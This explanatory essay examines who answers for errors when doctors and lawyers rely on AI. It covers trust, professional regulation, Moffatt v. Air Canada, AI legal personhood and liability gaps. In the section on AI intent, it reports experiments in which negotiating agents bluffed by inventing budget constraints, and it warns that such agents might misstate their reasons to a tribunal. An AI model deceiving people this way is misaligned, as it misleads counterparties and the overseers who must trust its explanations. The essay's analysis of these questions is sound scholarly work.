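# Accountability and Trust in AI-Assisted Professional Decisions: Why Regulated Practices Still Need a Responsible Entity

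## What do trust and accountability mean in a regulated profession?

Accountability in AI-assisted professional work concerns who must answer, and to whom, when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional acts on an AI system's output and the work goes wrong. AI systems now draft contracts and court filings, search case law, summarise medical records and suggest diagnoses. The share of American physicians using AI tools rose from 38% to 68% in 2024, according to *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable*, an American Medical Association news article (Justice, 2025). These professionals still work under rules that predate the technology. They need a licence to practise, they owe duties to the people they serve, and a tribunal can end their careers.

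Discussions of trust and accountability often treat two separate questions as one. The first is how often the system is right, on which tasks, and how anyone would know. The second is who has to explain an error, correct it and pay for it. A system could be right 99 times in 100 before anyone has settled who is responsible for its errors, and a surgeon may be fully answerable for every result even if those results are mediocre.

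### A calculator, a colleague and a surgeon

Suppose a hospital doctor works out a drug dose on a calculator and asks a colleague to watch a patient for an hour. The doctor relies on the calculator, and reliance means acting on the expectation that a person or tool will perform as it has before. If the calculator fails, the sensible response is to replace it. If the colleague forgets the patient, the doctor can fairly demand to know why, and feel let down by a poor answer.

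In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people means counting on their good will, whereas relying on them may mean counting only on their habits, fear or self-interest. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Similarly, shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop may have to keep buying there, counting on new security guards to deter poisoners. They still rely on the people around them, though they no longer trust them. As a first approximation, Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

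Baier goes on to treat trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with some valued thing and gives them some discretion over how to look after it. That discretion has limits, so a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the motive. Surgery fits the model closely because patients hand over their bodies for a stated purpose and, once unconscious, depend heavily on the surgeon's judgement about matters they could not have specified beforehand.

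Trust is an attitude one person has towards another, whereas trustworthiness is a property of that other person. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, show how easily one can exist without the other. Zholia Alemi's patients very probably trusted her, but she practised as a psychiatrist in Britain for more than 20 years without any medical qualification before a court convicted her of fraud. Prejudice can also lead a patient to doubt a good doctor because of the doctor's sex or race.

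Ordinary speech blurs the differences between moral responsibility, liability and accountability. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to judge it, and to bear consequences such as damages, discipline or loss of a licence. A surgeon whose patient dies after faultless surgery may have to account for the death at an inquest without owing any compensation. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake although its managers did nothing blameworthy. A surgeon who operates drunk but harms no one deserves blame and may lose the licence, though there is no injury for a civil court to compensate.

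### The argument over trusting AI

An AI system that suggests a diagnosis somewhat resembles both a calculator and a colleague. Ryan (2020) argued in *In AI We Trust* that we can rely on AI, as we do on a calculator, but cannot trust it as we would a colleague. He was criticising the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI, which had proposed in 2019 that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it.

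Ryan divides trust into its components and considers whether AI can meet each one. People who trust have confidence in the other party, believe it is competent and make themselves vulnerable to its actions. Ryan accepts that AI can meet these conditions. But trust can also be betrayed, and it involves a belief about why the other party will do what it is trusted to do. On the affective account, which derives from Baier, the trusted party acts from good will and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Ryan holds that AI systems feel nothing, so nothing matters to them. On the normative account, the trusted party understands what it ought to do and can fairly be blamed when it falls short. Ryan denies that AI can bear that responsibility either.

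On the remaining, rational account, trust is simply a well-founded prediction. AI can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan replies that this kind of prediction is just reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict that he will treat them decently, and he may disappoint them, but he cannot betray them because they never trusted him. Ryan also has a practical worry that calling AI trustworthy lets the people who build and use it evade their own responsibility.

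Ryan wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. Doctors and lawyers now use general models that can do much of what a junior colleague does. That weakens the comparison with a calculator, but Ryan had already granted that AI could be competent, and his argument is about motive and blame. Philosophers still distinguish trust from reliance, as he did. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) tie honesty to trust rather than to reliance, and conclude that the concept applies only to AI systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons.

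Perhaps the most useful reply to Ryan comes from the philosopher Philip Nickel, whose view, as Durán and Pozzi describe it, accepts most of what Ryan believes about machines. A physician who lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery hands over some discretionary authority and expects the system to work as it should, which is a stronger attitude than predicting that it will. In Nickel's view, designers and developers have a moral duty to meet that expectation. Durán and Pozzi object that this may amount to trusting the developers through the machine. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, moves further from Ryan. It sets aside whether AI systems really hold justified beliefs and proposes basing trust on properties that people can verify, such as demonstrated competence.

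The word "trust" matters less to a patient or client than the dispute suggests, because Ryan and Nickel both leave the obligations with human beings. Every profession also has a counterpart to the sexist employer, such as the surgeon who takes care only for fear of losing their licence. By Ryan's standard that surgeon is merely reliable, but accountability still makes the patient safer.

### Who answers, to whom and for what

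Mark Bovens, a political scientist writing about the European Union, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition as one of its foundations.

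For Bovens, being held to account differs from volunteering information because the person could face consequences. Those consequences need not actually follow, and the forum need not be the one to impose them. An ombudsman who can expose bad practice but cannot punish it still counts as a forum, provided that someone else can act on the finding. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, though people who expect questions tend to adjust their behaviour beforehand.

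Bovens's definition of accountability is narrower than common usage. Bagave and colleagues found that writers on healthcare AI use the word to mean liability, responsibility or transparency, and that engineers propose to provide it through blockchain records, data loggers and explainable AI (methods for showing why a model produced a given output). Under Bovens's definition, these tools only provide material for an account. A complete log of a diagnostic system's actions makes nobody accountable until a person has to explain it to a body that can act on the explanation.

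Bovens also noted that one actor must often answer to several forums that apply different criteria, which he called the problem of many eyes. A doctor or lawyer can face this problem after a single mistake.

| Forum | Who answers | What the forum asks | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client or patient, through a complaint | Usually the firm, clinic or hospital | Was this the service we could expect? | Explanation, apology, corrected work, refund |
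| Regulator and disciplinary tribunal | The professional, and in some places the firm | Did the conduct meet the profession's code? | Warning, fine, suspension, loss of licence |
| Civil court | The professional, the employer or both | Did poor work cause loss or injury? | Damages |
| Criminal court | The professional, occasionally the organisation | Did anyone commit an offence? | Fine or prison |

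A civil court usually judges a professional by the standard of care, the level of skill that a reasonably competent member of the profession would show in the circumstances. A tribunal applies the profession's code and can act even if no client has lost anything.

### How a profession makes someone answer

A profession is regulated when the law reserves certain work, or a title, for people approved by a public body. State medical boards license American doctors, and a state's highest court usually controls who may practise law there. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors, while the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorises solicitors in England and Wales. Applicants must typically pass examinations, complete supervised practice and satisfy the regulator about their character. Clients can seldom check any of this themselves, so they depend on the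 regulator having done it. In Alemi's case, the General Medical Council had accepted a forged degree certificate.

A licence brings duties of competence, confidentiality and loyalty to the client's interests. Many of these apply even if no contract mentions them. For example, a National Health Service patient has no contract with the surgeon, but the surgeon still owes the patient a duty of care.

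Professional bodies back those duties with discipline. Bovens describes them as writing codes that bind every member and enforcing those codes through review by peers. A tribunal can remove a British doctor from the register, and the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal can strike a solicitor off the roll. American boards and courts can suspend or revoke a licence. Discipline mainly aims to protect future clients, so a case can go ahead without a claimant, and settling with an injured client does not end it.

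Clients seek compensation through the civil courts, where they must usually prove a breach of duty and a resulting loss. Insurance is compulsory in some professions because a judgment is worth little against someone who cannot pay. Doctors in the United Kingdom must have adequate insurance or indemnity cover to practise, and the health service covers its staff for their work in its hospitals. The Solicitors Regulation Authority requires law firms to buy insurance that meets its minimum terms. In the United States, only some states require doctors to carry malpractice insurance. Oregon requires it of lawyers in private practice, but most states do not, so whether a client with a sound claim is compensated can depend on whether the lawyer chose to buy insurance.

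### A person, a firm or both

Several people usually contribute to professional work, and outsiders struggle to tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the organisation accountable as a single body, without having to identify who was at fault. It can hold the person at the top answerable for everyone below. It can hold every member answerable for the whole, which most people consider unfair except in small groups that decide together. Or it can judge each individual on their own contribution. Bovens thinks individual judgement is the most morally adequate and gives the disciplinary tribunal for physicians as an example. But a tribunal looking closely at one doctor may miss an understaffed ward or badly chosen software.

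In practice the law combines these approaches. The responsible entity is the identifiable person or organisation, or both, that the law, a regulator and the client can hold to account for professional work. A sole practitioner is both the person and the firm. After a botched operation in an English public hospital, the patient normally sues the NHS trust that runs it, while the General Medical Council may pursue the surgeon. The Solicitors Regulation Authority can act against a law firm as well as the solicitors in it. Most American states discipline lawyers only as individuals, although New York and New Jersey can also discipline firms.

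Advice to hospitals about AI likewise assigns responsibility to both clinicians and executives. Justice quotes Margaret Lozovatsky, a physician who leads digital health work at the American Medical Association, as insisting that clinical decisions stay with clinicians. In its guidance, the association also tells health systems to begin by establishing accountability among their executives, who decide which tools to adopt and who monitors them.

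### The parties to an AI-assisted decision

When a professional uses AI, the chain of people and organisations behind the advice grows longer:

- The model developer makes the general AI model.
- The vendor builds a product on that model, or on one of its own, and sells it.
- The practice is the regulated business that uses the product in serving clients, such as a law firm, clinic or hospital.
- The professional is the licensed person who asks the questions, reads the answers and gives or withholds sign-off, the formal adoption of work as one's own.
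- The client, or in medicine the patient, receives the advice or treatment and bears the harm if it is wrong.

One company can fill two of these roles, as when a developer sells its model directly to hospitals. The AI system is not on the list because it has no legal personality, the status that lets a company hold duties and be sued.

Many AI products sold to lawyers and doctors are grounded, meaning they retrieve passages from chosen sources, such as case law or clinical guidelines, and cite them in their answers. Professionals can check these citations whatever the quality of the answer.

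The forums in the table do not have the same power over everyone in the chain. A disciplinary tribunal can question the professional, and in some places the practice, but it has no licence to take away from a vendor or model developer. Those companies answer to their customers under contract, to the courts under general law and, where a product counts as a medical device, to a product regulator. The client has usually not dealt with the vendor or the developer and may not know their names.

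## Can an AI system itself be held accountable?

An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, prosecute it or bring it before a disciplinary tribunal. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes the law there this way, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on technology and English law, starts from the same point. The same is true in American law. Legislators could change this, since they have already made companies legal persons. Whether they should depends on what an AI system could do if it were held to account.

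### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed a last-minute flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare up to 90 days after flying. Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, recount that Moffatt paid full price and applied for a partial refund within a week. Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* points out that the chatbot had also linked to a page that contradicted its advice, since the airline did not accept applications after travel.

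Air Canada refused to pay. According to Business Law Today, it later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline also pointed to the link and said it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took a claim for the fare difference, about C$880, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

The tribunal ruled in February 2024 that Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave out wrong information through its chatbot, and Moffatt lost money by relying on it. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) puts the damages at C$650.88.

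The case became famous for Air Canada's defence that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for the information on the site (Low, 2024).

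Air Canada may never have made the argument so bluntly. It would probably have failed even if Moffatt had been talking to a human employee, because employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers. The ruling carries little weight as precedent, and Hedley (2024), who opened the discussion on the same list, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Still, if the defence had succeeded, Moffatt would have been left with a claim against software that had no assets.

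### Testing a system against each part of accountability

Owing a duty is the easiest requirement of accountability for an AI system to meet, because the law already imposes duties on things without minds, such as a company's duty of care to its customers. A legislature could put an AI system under a similar duty, though it would have to settle what the duty required. The Law Commission raises the difficulty of comparing an AI system with a reasonable professional when the system may be better at some tasks and worse at others.

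Explaining its conduct truthfully is harder for an AI system. A doctor can tell a tribunal which symptoms seemed important and why. An AI system can also produce a fluent explanation on request, but the Law Commission warns that the explanation may not be reliable. The model generates it much as it generated the original advice, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced that advice. Even designers with full access to the system may be unable to say why it gave a particular output. The Law Commission acknowledges that nobody can read a person's reasons from the firing of their synapses either. People also misremember and rationalise. But a tribunal can cross-examine a doctor, and a doctor who lies risks their career.

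An AI system cannot pay damages because it cannot own anything. Legislators could change that, and most proposals to give AI systems legal personality depend on such a change.

Whether an AI system can be held accountable depends partly on whether it can lose something it values. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent*, a Stanford white paper on AI and legal intent, that nobody can punish, deter or shame an AI system. They add that an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own over many steps, can reappear as another copy of itself. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that an agent has goals and needs money and computing power to pursue them. A court could take those away, and the threat might affect the agent's behaviour even if it felt no fear. The article accepts that much more work is needed to show whether legal incentives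 would have this effect. With today's products, however, the agent's goals mostly come from whoever deployed it, so when a court cuts off a hospital's diagnostic agent, the hospital bears the loss.

Of the penalties a professional can face, being barred from practice seems to come closest to one that could apply to an AI system. A hospital can stop using a system, and a product regulator can order it off the market, much as a tribunal can strike off a surgeon. But an AI system has no licence to lose, and when the insurer Nippon Life complained that ChatGPT was practising law without one, it sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer.

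Correcting or withdrawing an AI system differs from sanctioning it. When Air Canada began updating its chatbot, it was correcting a fault, as a hospital does when it recalibrates a scanner. Striking off a surgeon protects future patients, but it is also a loss that the surgeon could foresee and had reason to avoid, and it warns other surgeons. Withdrawing an AI system gives the same protection, but any warning reaches only the people who sell or use it.

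Withdrawal does not depend on the system's legal status either. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even if American law recognised an AI system as a natural person with fundamental rights, the law would still permit a mandatory off-switch in almost every situation where safety required one. The suspension would have to be reversible, preserve the system's weights and state, and come with regular safety reviews. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. A reversible suspension is similar to suspending a doctor during an investigation.

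### Does AI act with intent?

The case for holding an AI system accountable would be stronger if the system could act on purpose. Gervais and Nay argue that it can, in the sense of purpose that courts use. Courts cannot see into minds, so they infer intent from conduct. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed away his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and behaviour reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge to them.

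On this view, intent is a tool for deciding who is bound, who is to blame and who must take extra care. The relevant evidence is behaviour, and Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to collect it.

In the first, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the environment kept breaking: software went missing, file permissions failed, network ports clashed and settings became corrupted. Over 50 trials, the agent rarely just repeated a failed command and usually tried another approach, sometimes switching programming languages. It often failed to finish, but it never replaced the assigned goal with an easier one. It finished more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than under mild disruption, apparently because it abandoned the broken tools altogether.

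In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence, one for the buyer and one for the seller, with broad aims and no script. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in under half the rounds allowed. The agents also bluffed, inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions.

A court would have little trouble finding purpose if a human employee behaved this way. The experiments provide less evidence about who should answer for the behaviour, because people had set the agents' goals in both. Gervais and Nay also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed, ran and provisionally assessed the tests with minimal human steering. Nay has a commercial interest as well, since his company, Norm Ai, is building legal infrastructure for AI agents (Nay, 2026, *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective*).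 Its engineers have scored successive Claude models for intentionality, and the average rose from 7.39 for a March 2024 model to 9.48 for a February 2026 model.

The bluffing matters most for professional work because an agent that invents a budget ceiling to win a negotiation might also misstate its reasons to a tribunal if that served its goal. This is another reason to doubt its explanations of its own decisions.

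Yet Gervais and Nay reject personality for AI. They separate status, meaning who counts as a legal person, from attribution, meaning whose conduct an act legally counts as. A court can treat an AI system's behaviour as purposeful and attribute it to the business that deployed it. They argue that this does not make the system a person in all but name, because attribution works one doctrine at a time. A finding that supports a negligence claim does not also make the system a criminal or give it the right to own property. The accountable party is still a human or a corporation. The law has long treated dangerous animals similarly, holding the keeper liable without asking whether the animal was at fault.

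### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility can always be attributed to someone. In 2004 Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. People can fairly be held responsible only for what they could foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes its behaviour in advance, so a fault can be traced to a person. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, and neither the programmer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a new situation. Matthias concluded that when such a machine causes harm, nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

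Many current AI products do not keep learning from each case. But their makers still train them instead of writing out their rules, so much of the unpredictability that worried Matthias remains.

The usual reply is that someone chose to deploy the system. Gervais and Nay develop this argument using the criminal law of recklessness, which covers people who knowingly take a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if they did not foresee the particular harm. A hospital that puts a system on its wards without adequate safeguards, knowing that it sometimes behaves unpredictably, can be held accountable for that decision. Pleading ignorance becomes harder as evidence about how such systems behave accumulates.

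The Law Commission tests a similar reply against the civil law of negligence. It imagines a household robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The maker might argue that the accident was unforeseeable. But a very small risk can be foreseeable in law, and the claimant need not show that anyone foresaw the exact mechanism. It is foreseeable enough that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child. The family's negligence claim could still fail if the maker had taken every reasonable precaution. The Law Commission observes that this already happens with harm caused by people, since not every injury is someone's legal fault.

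Criminal law leaves a larger gap in accountability. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements increase sales. The relevant English offence requires the company to have known the statements were false or to have been reckless about whether they were. If no employee read the messages and the risk had seemed remote, the company may not be convicted.

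Holding people responsible for choosing to deploy a system therefore answers Matthias only in part. Negligence still requires fault, and some victims will not find any. But compensation does not always depend on fault, as when a hospital has to pay for an employee's mistake. Matthias's problem is strongest where the aim is to blame someone. It is weaker in a licensed profession than on a factory floor, because a solicitor or surgeon owed the client a duty before any software was involved and decided how far to rely on it.

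### The case for making AI a legal person

If the law can leave some victims with no one to sue, one remedy is to make the AI system itself a legal person. Legal personality is a bundle of rights and obligations that legislators can vary. It usually includes the ability to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The Law Commission notes that companies have a different bundle from human beings, and that legal systems have granted forms of personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. On this reasoning, an AI system could be a legal person without having a mind. Ryan's objection that an AI system cannot act from good will does not matter much here either, since companies are not required to act from good will.

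The Law Commission lists three arguments for giving AI systems legal personality. Personality could fill liability gaps, could encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' debts, and might even give the systems a reason to behave safely. The Commission calls the idea "perhaps radical" and does not propose it, adding that it is not clear that any current system is advanced enough to warrant it.

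The European Parliament had gone further in February 2017, when it passed a resolution recommending that the European Commission consider whether robots should eventually have their own legal status, under which at least the most advanced autonomous machines could become "electronic persons". A group of experts in AI and other fields replied in an open letter that legal personality for robots was ethically and legally inappropriate, and the idea did not advance. Gervais and Nay mention a more sympathetic explanation from Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger, that the proposal failed because it left unclear which duties would fall on whom.

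Recent proposals concern more capable systems. AI Frontiers reports that the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein favour letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, so that courts have something to take from them. The case for this is strongest when an agent acts on its own and causes harm that nobody can trace to a negligent person. AI Frontiers opposes banning legal personality for AI, but says that today's large language models probably should not have it.

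### No assets, no deterrent and a shield for the owners

The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because people run companies. AI Frontiers concedes that corporate deterrence works on individuals who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. A fine changes a company's behaviour because a director has to explain the fine. An AI system that was a legal person with nobody behind it would have no director to do this.

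To be held accountable, an AI system would also need money, which someone would have to provide. A company's owners normally lose only what they put in. In return for this limited liability, English law requires the company to register, name its directors and the people who control it, and file accounts. The Law Commission suggests that AI systems would need similar requirements, and warns that developers could otherwise use them as "liability shields".

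Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that the liability shield would be unusually strong. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business into many of them, each with little capital. Many would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail at once. The abstract of his paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

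Suppose a vendor with $50 million behind its diagnostic service divides the service into 1,000 AI persons holding $50,000 each. A patient with a $1 million injury could have recovered the full amount from the undivided business, but can now recover only $50,000. If a shared defect injures one such patient per entity, the losses total $1 billion, while the entities together still hold only $50 million. Insurance pools can cope with failures that happen separately, but a shared defect would cause many at once. Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentive matters most, yet under current liability rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm.

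A legislature could require every AI person to carry insurance, which would make up for its lack of assets. But the vendor or the practice would presumably pay the premiums, and the legislature could require that business to insure itself instead. Gervais and Nay mention compulsory insurance, pooled compensation funds and enterprise liability as ways to compensate victims without creating a new kind of legal person. Legal personality would then add little for clients of a law firm or hospital, where there is always a business to sue. It might add more for an agent with no traceable owner.

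Other objections to holding an AI system accountable go beyond compensation. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that human-like rights require a consciousness of the right kind, which current neural networks are unlikely to have, and that the swarm-like nature of the newest systems makes the problem worse. A tribunal would also find it hard to say which entity should appear if a thousand copies of a model gave advice on the same morning and one of them got it wrong.

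### American states that bar AI personality

Four American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Idaho's law was aimed mainly at rights for animals and the natural environment, but it also covers AI. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for a list of things that includes AI, plants, land and the weather. Because Utah defines personhood as having both rights and obligations, a court there could not treat an AI system as a defendant or a property owner. Tennessee's law, which FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records as Public Chapter 781, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

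More bills are in progress. AI Frontiers counted 12 states that had seen such legislation by September 2026. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, though LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after April. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill that would also stop people using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

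The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises these laws as premature and too categorical, and AI Frontiers would prefer narrower bans, such as a ban on AI systems voting. The laws have little immediate effect because AI systems already had no legal personality. They mostly stop judges from granting it. They also prevent a business that deploys a chatbot in one of these states from using the defence raised in Moffatt.

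The bans leave open the possibility that an AI system could run a company. Gervais and Nay report that the law of several American states lets an AI system operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, and AI Frontiers notes that the bans do not say whether non-persons may run a corporation. The company would be the legal person and the AI system only its manager. A harmed customer could sue the company, but might recover only the money its owners had left in it.

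## If the AI is usually right, why is trust in it not enough?

Nobody can sue an AI system or strike it off a professional register, but that would matter less if the system rarely made mistakes. People already rely on many things without questioning them, as when a doctor reads a potassium level off a laboratory report without asking how the analyser produced it, or passengers sleep while an autopilot flies the plane. If an AI system has a better record than the professional it assists, a patient seems to have the same reason to rely on it. Anyone who insists on the professional accepts a higher risk of harm to have someone to blame.

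### The argument from accuracy

There is now good evidence that AI can be more accurate than professionals. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) ran 150 simulated primary-care consultations in Polish, in which each doctor or AI system had to question the patient before giving a diagnosis and a plan. Eight physicians named the correct main diagnosis in 57% of cases, while five AI systems did so in 67% to 82%. Physician reviewers judged 26% of the doctors' treatment plans poor or very poor, against 5% for Claude Opus 5, a general model from Anthropic. Doctorina, which scored highest on diagnosis, comes from a vendor that employs most of the study's authors, but four general models from other companies also beat the physicians on diagnosis.

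Putting a professional in charge of the system does not necessarily make it more accurate. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who could not scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but again did not reliably beat the AI alone. The case for a responsible entity therefore cannot depend on that entity always improving the answers.

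### Fifty errors against twenty

Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 cases a year. Its professionals make 50 harmful mistakes, and a new AI system would make 20. If each mistake injures one patient, switching to the AI would mean 30 fewer injured patients a year. A patient choosing in advance would sensibly take a 2% risk over a 5% one. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to switch, and once competent professionals generally used the AI, a clinic that didn't might even face legal claims.

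The figure of 30 doesn't show how many of the 20, if any, are patients whom the professionals would have treated correctly. That number depends on how far the two sets of mistakes overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure this overlap on their own cases before adopting a model. In its worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. Replacing the clinicians with the model would cut errors from 95 to 75, sparing 80 patients but harming 60 others.

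In the invented clinic, if the AI's errors and the professionals' errors are unrelated, the professionals would also have got about one (5%) of the AI's 20 wrong cases wrong. The AI then spares 49 people from harm and injures 19 who would otherwise have been fine. Real errors probably overlap more, because some cases are hard for everyone. In the Polish consultations, all five AI systems missed the main diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who saw the case missed it too.

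One of the 19 might be a woman with chest pain whom the AI sent home and whom the clinic's doctors would have sent to hospital. The clinic now injures fewer patients, but that does not explain what went wrong in her case, pay for her care, or stop the system from sending home the next woman with the same symptoms. The 50 patients injured each year under the old arrangement needed the same things and could look to the clinic for them. Better accuracy is a good reason to use the AI system, but not to release the clinic from answering for the errors that remain.

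Holding the clinic responsible also gives it more reason to be accurate. Suppose each injury costs $200,000 and the clinic must pay for all of them. Errors cost it $10 million a year with the professionals and $4 million with the AI, so it would save $6 million a year by switching and another $200,000 for each remaining error it prevented. If nobody is liable, the injured patients bear the $4 million themselves, and the clinic saves nothing by finding out why 20 cases went wrong. The law usually requires a clinic to pay only if it was at fault, so the real incentive is weaker, but it still favors accuracy.

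### Who is in charge of a laboratory or an autopilot

Laboratories and autopilots support the argument from accuracy less than they first seem to. American federal law requires a laboratory that tests patients' samples to have a certificate and a qualified director responsible for its operation. The laboratory must run quality controls and, for many tests, analyse samples from an outside programme that checks its results against known answers. If it finds that it has reported a wrong result, it must promptly tell whoever ordered the test and issue a correction.

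Under these rules, the federal regulator announced in July 2016 that it was revoking the certificate of a California laboratory run by the blood-testing company Theranos and barring the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or operating a laboratory for two years. Doctors who had ordered Theranos tests could hardly have spotted the problems from the numbers on a report.

Aviation has similar arrangements. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, whether or not the autopilot is on. On most international flights, the airline owes compensation up to a fixed amount for a passenger's death or injury, even if no one proves fault. Manufacturers can also be liable. Regulators had approved the Boeing 737 MAX before its automated flight-control software, acting on faulty sensor data, pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346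 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing later accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in the second crash.

A doctor can sensibly rely on a potassium result without checking it because other people check the analyser and answer for it. The laboratory director does not repeat every test. A hospital could treat an AI system in a similar way, by testing it on local cases, tracking its errors and switching it off when it gets worse. That may protect patients more than having a tired professional review every answer, since reviewers can miss many of a machine's mistakes.

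Someone has to keep doing this work because a track record describes one version of a system on one mix of cases. Amoei and colleagues warn that an updated model can improve on average while making more of its errors on cases that clinicians also get wrong. They want named people to have the power to pause the tool and the duty to order a new audit after any material change of version. Results can vary even without an update. When Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina twice on the same 150 cases, the two runs both found the main diagnosis or both missed it in only 85% of cases.

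### Could something else do the job?

A responsible entity gives clients several things that an accuracy score does not, and other arrangements could supply some of them.

Compensation is the easiest to replace. New Zealand has compensated accident victims without proof of fault since 1974, and its scheme now covers injuries from medical treatment. In exchange, patients mostly cannot sue for damages. A fund like this could pay all 20 of the clinic's injured patients, including those whose care was not negligent and who would probably get nothing from an English or American court. A no-fault scheme therefore handles compensation better than a responsible entity does.

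But alongside its compensation scheme, New Zealand has a commissioner who investigates patients' complaints and a tribunal that disciplines health practitioners. Even the scheme itself depends on accountable people, because it covers a treatment injury only if the patient sought or received treatment from a registered health professional, or at the direction of one. Someone harmed by following a chatbot's advice at home would probably not meet that condition.

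Insurance is a weaker substitute for a responsible entity. Liability insurance pays only when the insured person is liable, so it already requires one. A patient could buy accident cover before an operation, which would pay regardless of who was at fault. But the patient would then be paying for the clinic's mistakes, and the clinic would have less reason to prevent them.

Other pressures can also motivate vendors to prevent errors. Regulators approve some medical software before sale, which forces vendors to test it, and competition then rewards the more accurate product. Both pressures mainly improve average accuracy. A vendor whose system is right in 98% of cases gains little by fixing a fault that affects one patient in 10,000, and few clinics would see enough such patients to notice. Approval also covers only part of professional work. In the United States and England, lawyers can use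 contract-drafting software that no regulator has approved.

Accountability can get in the way of explanation, because a doctor who fears losing a licence may say as little as possible. Air accident investigators deal with this by establishing why a crash happened without deciding who should pay or face punishment, and England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body does similar work on harm to patients. Such bodies might well explain an AI system's failures better than a disciplinary hearing would. But they concentrate on cases with wider lessons and could not investigate all 20 of the clinic's errors. Somebody must also notice an error and tell the patient about it before anyone can investigate. In England, the healthcare provider has a legal duty of candour to tell the patient.

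Discipline deals with conduct that accuracy scores do not measure. Withdrawing a faulty system does nothing about a clinic owner who hid the 20 errors and would hide the next system's errors too. An employer can dismiss a dishonest manager, but only a regulator or court can stop that person from doing the same work elsewhere.

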